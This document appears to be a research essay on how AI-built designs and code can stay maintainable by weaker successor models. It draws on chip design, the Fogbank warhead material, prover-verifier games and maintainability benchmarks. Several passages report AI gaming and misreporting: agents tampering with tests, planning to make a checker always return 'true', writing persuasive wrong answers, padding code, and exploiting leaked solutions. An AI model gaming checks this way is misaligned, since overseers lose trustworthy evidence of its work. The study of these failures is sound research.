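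In August 2025, Princeton University announced that Sengupta would lead a $10 million project, funded jointly by government and industry, to design wireless and sensing chips with AI (*Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025). *K-TRAIL* (2026), which describes another AI method for designing radio circuits, cites two later conference papers from Sengupta. The first, from 2025, covers power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. The second, from 2026, covers low-noise amplifiers, and its title refers to a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If engineers can choose the style, a company might accept a slightly worse amplifier that its staff know how to adjust.

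The method in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* extends AI design to circuit boards with several layers. Engineers can give it a known type of layout as a reference, which might make the resulting design easier to recognize.

Neither Thompson's experiment nor these accounts of the Princeton chips show whether a later engineer or a weaker model could modify an AI-made design. A successor model would first have to recognize what the pattern does. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) studies whether models can do this, using designs based on Karahan's method. A more direct test would use two filters that perform equally well, one conventional and one designed by AI. Engineers and weaker models would try to modify each filter to work at a new frequency, with and without the builder's records. Simulations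 would be enough for a first comparison.

### Fogbank's missing impurity

A physical product can outlast the people who knew how to make it. This happened with a classified material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed new Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. But the original producers had kept few records in the 1980s, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

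The NNSA recognized the danger in 2000 and planned to build a new plant early, practice in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, and work at the pilot plant paused when the money went to other programs. The NNSA also shelved the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own report on an earlier warhead had warned against this "we did it before so we can do it again" reasoning.

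In March 2007, the NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to the substitute and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in its own journal in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, but modern purification methods removed too much of an impurity that the warheads needed. The original purification had left enough of it in the material. Once the team understood this, it worked out the right amount and added it as a separate step.

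In August 2009, the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that it had to rebuild a closed production line after many experienced people had retired. Both accounts could be partly right, because a recipe can survive and still leave out something its writers never noticed.

The original producers had never documented or controlled the impurity's effect, so better notes on what they knew might not have helped. A full chemical analysis of a good batch, or a stored sample, could have revealed the difference. An AI builder may also depend on something it hasn't noticed, so even an honest and complete explanation would leave it out.

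The Fogbank case also shows how much the difficulty of testing limits what a successor can change. Thompson could test a modified circuit in five seconds. The NNSA has to certify refurbished warheads without underground nuclear tests, and in 2000 it couldn't use its computer models to show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy strongly preferred the original because it had a record in past nuclear tests.

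### What a design record must hold

A decision record gives the reasons for a choice. The successor to a physical design also needs to know the conditions under which the design works, and how to check a changed version. A record for the bearing holder might look like this:

```
Load:        400 N from the shaft, in any direction
             (fan maker's data sheet, May 2026)
Temperature: -10 to 60 °C
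Screws:      38 mm circle, fixed by the fan's frame
Wall:        4 mm, the thinnest our foundry can cast
Fit:         hole 0.015 to 0.030 mm smaller than the bearing,
             both measured at 20 °C
Simulation:  input files, software version, material data,
             and the measured bending of a real holder at 400 N
Test:        800 N for one hour at 60 °C, on three holders from
             different batches; the bearing must not slip or turn
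```

The successor now knows that the wall is 4 mm thick because of the casting process, not the load. They can rerun the simulation with the 26 mm bearing and a 2 mm wall. If the thin wall is strong enough, a workshop can cut the holder from solid aluminum instead of casting it, and the screws can stay where they are. The successor then makes three holders and repeats the test.

The load has a source and a date because requirements can become outdated. When the NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, it tested the bomb under conditions the military no longer used, because the official requirements dated from the 1960s. The military should have reviewed the outdated requirement in 2001 and 2002 but did not change it until March 2006. Meanwhile, GAO found, the NNSA had spent time and money trying to develop a substitute material it turned out not to need.

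The fit depends on the temperature limit. Aluminum expands about 0.000011 mm per millimeter more than steel for each degree of warming. Between 20 and 60 °C, the hole for a 26 mm bearing therefore grows 26 × 0.000011 × 40 = 0.011 mm more than the bearing. The loosest permitted fit is 0.015 mm tight at 20 °C, so it is still 0.004 mm tight at 60 °C. If somebody moves the fan to a drying room at 80 °C, the difference grows to 0.017 mm and the bearing can come loose, although nobody has changed the design.

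The successor should first run the simulation on the old holder and compare the result with the recorded measurement. If the two disagree, the simulation can't be trusted for the new holder either. The input files also let a later maintainer rerun the simulation in better software. By 2007, computer models had improved enough to give the NNSA more confidence in its analysis of substitutes for Fogbank.

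The test uses several batches in case one part performs well only because of a peculiarity in its material. Thompson similarly proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favor circuits that worked on all of them.

A model can write most of this record while it designs the part, but somebody has to make a real holder and measure it to find out how much it bends. If the model is likely to become unavailable soon, it makes sense to build and test a first part early, while the model can still explain or correct any difference from its simulation.

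## Training and testing a model to build for weaker successors

Most of the precautions so far depend on someone asking the builder to take them. A company could instead train a model to produce work that a weaker successor can maintain. The company would need a way to score maintainability thousands of times, but code is usually scored on whether it passes its tests.

### What a reward for passing tests leaves out

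In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a function, and five pass the tests. Of those five, one is neatly organized and four are tangled. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 5/8 = 0.625. Each passing version scores 0.375 above the average, so training encourages each tangled version as much as the neat one. Since four of the five are tangled, the model mostly learns to write tangled code.

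The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) still recommends tests as the main reward for fixing reported bugs, because a fix either works or doesn't. But a model can also pass by writing special cases for the test inputs or tampering with the tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a training run at a leading laboratory in which an agent planned to make the checking function always return "true".

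The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues that it's much easier to set up training in which a model has to pass tests or win a high preference score than training in which it has to guide a person through a task or write code that people can easily build on. A test suite may run in seconds, while a person might need an afternoon to extend a program, and the result depends on that person's skill. Panickssery thinks the problem will remain even when AI is far better than people at programming, because people will still need to be able to check its work and intervene.

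### A game between a strong model and a small checker

A small model can stand in for the person. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and others. A large model, the prover, writes out solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges whether each one is correct.

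Researchers first trained a prover, a model that writes solutions, only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions were eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can therefore make its work harder to follow than it was before training.

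The game itself proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practices on other problems in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover has to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover has to write a convincing wrong one.
3. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from earlier provers, so it is harder to fool.

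In the version that worked best, the reward compares each solution with others for the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions, which the verifier scores at 4, 2 and 0, for an average of 2. The first solution is 2 points above average, so it earns +2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other two get −1 whether or not they are correct, so a correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns no more than a wrong one.

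Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than those of the model before training, and just as easy to judge. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained only on right answers, at about 60% compared with 80% (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

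The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier was trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's training compute. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover ended up weak and hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have fixed this, but a company that trained a builder this way should probably try verifiers of several sizes.

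A prover can win the verifier's approval by being persuasive instead of correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded approval alone, provers learned to get high scores with mostly wrong answers. The full game limits this because its rewards also depend on the known answers. A program rarely has one known right answer, so tests would have to be used instead, and tests can miss errors.

The contractors also judged only whether a solution was correct. A maintainer has to change the work, so they need to know what else depends on each part.

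### Later work on legibility

Kim and Lee avoided most of the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between two models, a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to answer correctly. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with their version of the original game was right 22.3% of the time. They suspect it did so badly partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

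The same division of labor could suit code. A builder could write a program in whatever way works best, and a second model could reorganize it for the successor. However, checking that a rewritten program still behaves the same is much harder than checking that two solutions give the same number, as the CodeThread experiments showed.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weak one. They collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning by 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They then gave two much smaller models increasingly long portions of each piece and had them try to finish the problem.

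More accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th of 12 in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, coming third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Models that wrote concisely usually ranked in the middle or lower for usefulness, probably because they skipped steps that a weak reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues also found that existing reward models' scores were poor predictors of how useful the reasoning would be to a weak model. A company therefore can't assume that a general preference score already rewards legibility.

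All three experiments used problems with short, known answers. Kirchner and colleagues named coding as a next step, but work on code has mostly used other rewards.

### Rewarding code that looks maintainable

A static analyzer is a program that finds suspicious patterns in code without running it. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) presents REAL, which rewards a model both for passing tests and for writing code that such an analyzer doesn't flag. Both rewards are needed. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that a model trained on the quality score alone learned to write empty code or only comments, which leave an analyzer nothing to flag.

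Even rewarding a model for both passing tests and avoiding analyzer warnings may do little besides reduce the warnings. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes two Gemma 4 models trained this way. It compares them with the untrained models, which wrote four solutions to each task, from which a program picked the one that did best on the visible tests and had the fewest warnings. The trained models' code had fewer warnings than these selected solutions, but it was no less complex, and two human readers rated it about the same. The larger model also lost 5.7 percentage points on an older correctness benchmark, though not on contests held after its training.

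Another option is a reward model, which learns to score code as a reviewer might. *Themis* (2026) describes one whose criteria for maintainability include descriptive names, consistent formatting, separate modules and comments where necessary. A builder could appear to meet these criteria by adding a comment to every line and splitting simple functions into pieces. Many reward models also give longer answers higher scores, which could add to the padding, and *Beyond Passing Tests* found no code study that corrects for this bias in training.

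All these rewards could make code tidier, as quality prompts do, without making the next change any easier.

### Rewarding success on later changes

A more direct approach is to test whether another model can change the code. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, MaintainBench, with more than 500 changes to small Python programs. One model or system writes the program, then a fixed model such as GPT-4o-mini has to add a feature, change the inputs or outputs, switch to another data structure or handle new errors.

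MaintainCoder is a set of prompts for existing models and involves no training. One agent analyzes the requirements, a second chooses standard design patterns, and two more design and criticize the structure. A fifth writes the code, and a sixth runs it and fixes problems. The table shows the share of changes that succeeded in at least one of five attempts, for programs based on three sets of problems.

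| Who wrote the original program | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 32.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| The same, without the last agent | 48.5% | 25.8% | 28.1% |

The improvement of more than 60% that Wang and colleagues advertise holds for DeepSeek-V3 on xCodeEval, but the same model improved by only 5% on APPS. Without its last agent, which finds and fixes faults with the help of a sample test, MaintainCoder produced programs that were harder to change than plain DeepSeek-V3's on two of the three sets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting with code that works. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the trouble agents inherit is mostly failing tests. MaintainCoder's original programs were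 also correct slightly more often, so better structure didn't reduce accuracy here.

One of the benchmark's measures, the number of lines changed as a percentage of the original program, would make a poor reward because a model could lower it by writing longer programs. On APPS, changing plain GPT-4o-mini programs took an average of 17.0 lines, or 140% of the original. Changing programs written with MaintainCoder took 19.0 lines, but this was only 29.4% of the original because those programs were longer.

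In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta (2026) made success on later tasks part of the training reward. Their agent does six tasks in a row in one session, mostly errands on a simulated smartphone, and keeps its files between tasks. The reward for each task is 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks after it. If each result is simplified to 1 for success or 0 for failure, a successful first task followed by two successes in the next five gets a reward of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2/5 = 0.91. With four successes in the next five, it gets 0.97.

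This gives the agent an incentive to leave behind work that later tasks can reuse. In one session, an untrained agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script and would have missed anyone further down the list. Tasks whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for tasks whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything.

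Training improved the agent's results in long sessions of coding tasks, which it had not practiced, from 25.6% to 42.0%. Most of this gain came from practicing with a long history visible, since an agent that practiced this way on single tasks, with no reward for later tasks, reached 41.3%. Froger and colleagues say the reward for later tasks contributed little.

The same agent did both the earlier and later coding tasks, and the benchmark restored the project's official code before each one, so the agent never had to extend its own changes. Training a model to build for weaker successors would require having a weaker model do the later tasks on the files the builder left.

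That reward would be harder to game than an analyzer's count, but a builder could still try. If it can guess the later requests, it can build those features in advance, along with many that nobody will want. It could also pass on a trick in its notes. In a faulty pilot run by Froger and colleagues, agents found that the project's hidden history contained the official solutions. They remembered this, and by the third task they solved everything. An agent rewarded for its successor's results would have good reason to write down such a discovery.

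### A handover test while the builder is available

A team that can't train its own model can still test what a model has built. The test proposed below combines parts of two existing protocols, the second phase of MaintainBench and the paired runs used by Pan and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that its results predict how maintenance will go years later.

Before the builder starts, someone who knows the users writes a list of plausible future changes, with tests for each. For the job that sends invoices to the tax office, one change might let the accounts department resend yesterday's rejected invoices. The builder never sees the list. After the builder finishes the program and its notes, the team saves a copy of everything and removes from the list any change whose tests already pass.

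The intended successor then attempts each change twice, once with the builder's notes and once without. Each attempt starts in a new session from the saved copy, with the same limits on time and cost, and the successor can't see the other attempt. An attempt succeeds if it passes the new tests and all the old ones that should still apply.

Suppose there are 40 changes. With the notes, the successor completes 30, and without them it completes 22:

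| | Succeeds without notes | Fails without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with notes | 20 | 10 |
| Fails with notes | 2 | 8 |

Only the 12 changes with different results are evidence of whether the notes helped. If the notes made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, and 79 of them have at least ten heads (66 with ten, 12 with eleven and one with twelve). Another 79 have at least ten tails, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is 2 × 79/4,096, or about 0.04.

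The notes probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The successor completed 20 percentage points more of the changes with the notes, with an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 36 points. If one of the ten changes that favored the notes had gone the other way, the split would have been 9 to 3 and the probability about 0.15. Models also give different results from one run to the next, so repeating the attempts is worthwhile if the team has the resources.

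The individual changes are more useful to the builder than the probability. It can read the successor's trajectories and repair whatever caused the trouble:

- The ten changes that succeeded only with notes show which information the successor needs. The builder may be able to put some of it into a test or a clearer function name, where it is harder to lose.
- In the two that succeeded only without notes, the notes may have misled the successor, or it may have been bad luck.
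- The eight that failed both times may need simpler code or a missing test. Some may just be too hard for this successor, which the team can check by asking the builder to attempt them.

After the repairs, the successor needs to be tested on new changes. If it tries the same 40 again and completes 36, the builder may only have written the answers to those 40 into the notes. A team could write 60 changes at the start and keep 20 for this second test.

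If the successor can complete 28 changes to another version of the program without notes, that version is probably the better one to inherit, since notes can get lost. If people will maintain the program, they should attempt some of the changes too. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, but nobody knows whether code written that way is easier for them to change.

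### The costs

Running the test is fairly cheap. In SlopCodeBench, the agents in the table cost about $1 to $8 per request, so 80 attempts would cost about $80 to $640. Writing 40 realistic changes with good tests takes much longer and needs people who know the business. The repairs also take some of the builder's time, which a company might prefer to spend on new features, especially if it expects to lose the builder soon.

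Training may also reduce performance. The drop from 80% to 60% in the prover-verifier game would be unacceptable for most software, but it may overstate the loss. Kim and Lee lost almost no performance by using a separate translator, and Froger and colleagues' agent did no worse on single coding tasks after its training. Neither result shows how much performance would be lost in making a large program easier for a weaker model to change. Some programs have to be complicated to be fast, and a team may decide to keep a fast version that only a strong model can change.

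The builder could also adapt its work too closely to one successor. Models already differ in which kind of handover notes help them most. Roytburg and colleagues found some reassuring evidence that two small models largely agreed on which strong models' reasoning was useful, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But nobody had trained those strong models to suit either small one. Once training or repeated repairs aim at a particular successor, the builder may start to rely on that model's habits, such as always reading a certain file first. The team should therefore run the final 20 changes with a second model from another company, one that played no part in the repairs. This test is also useful because the intended successor may be unavailable by the time the program needs its next big change.
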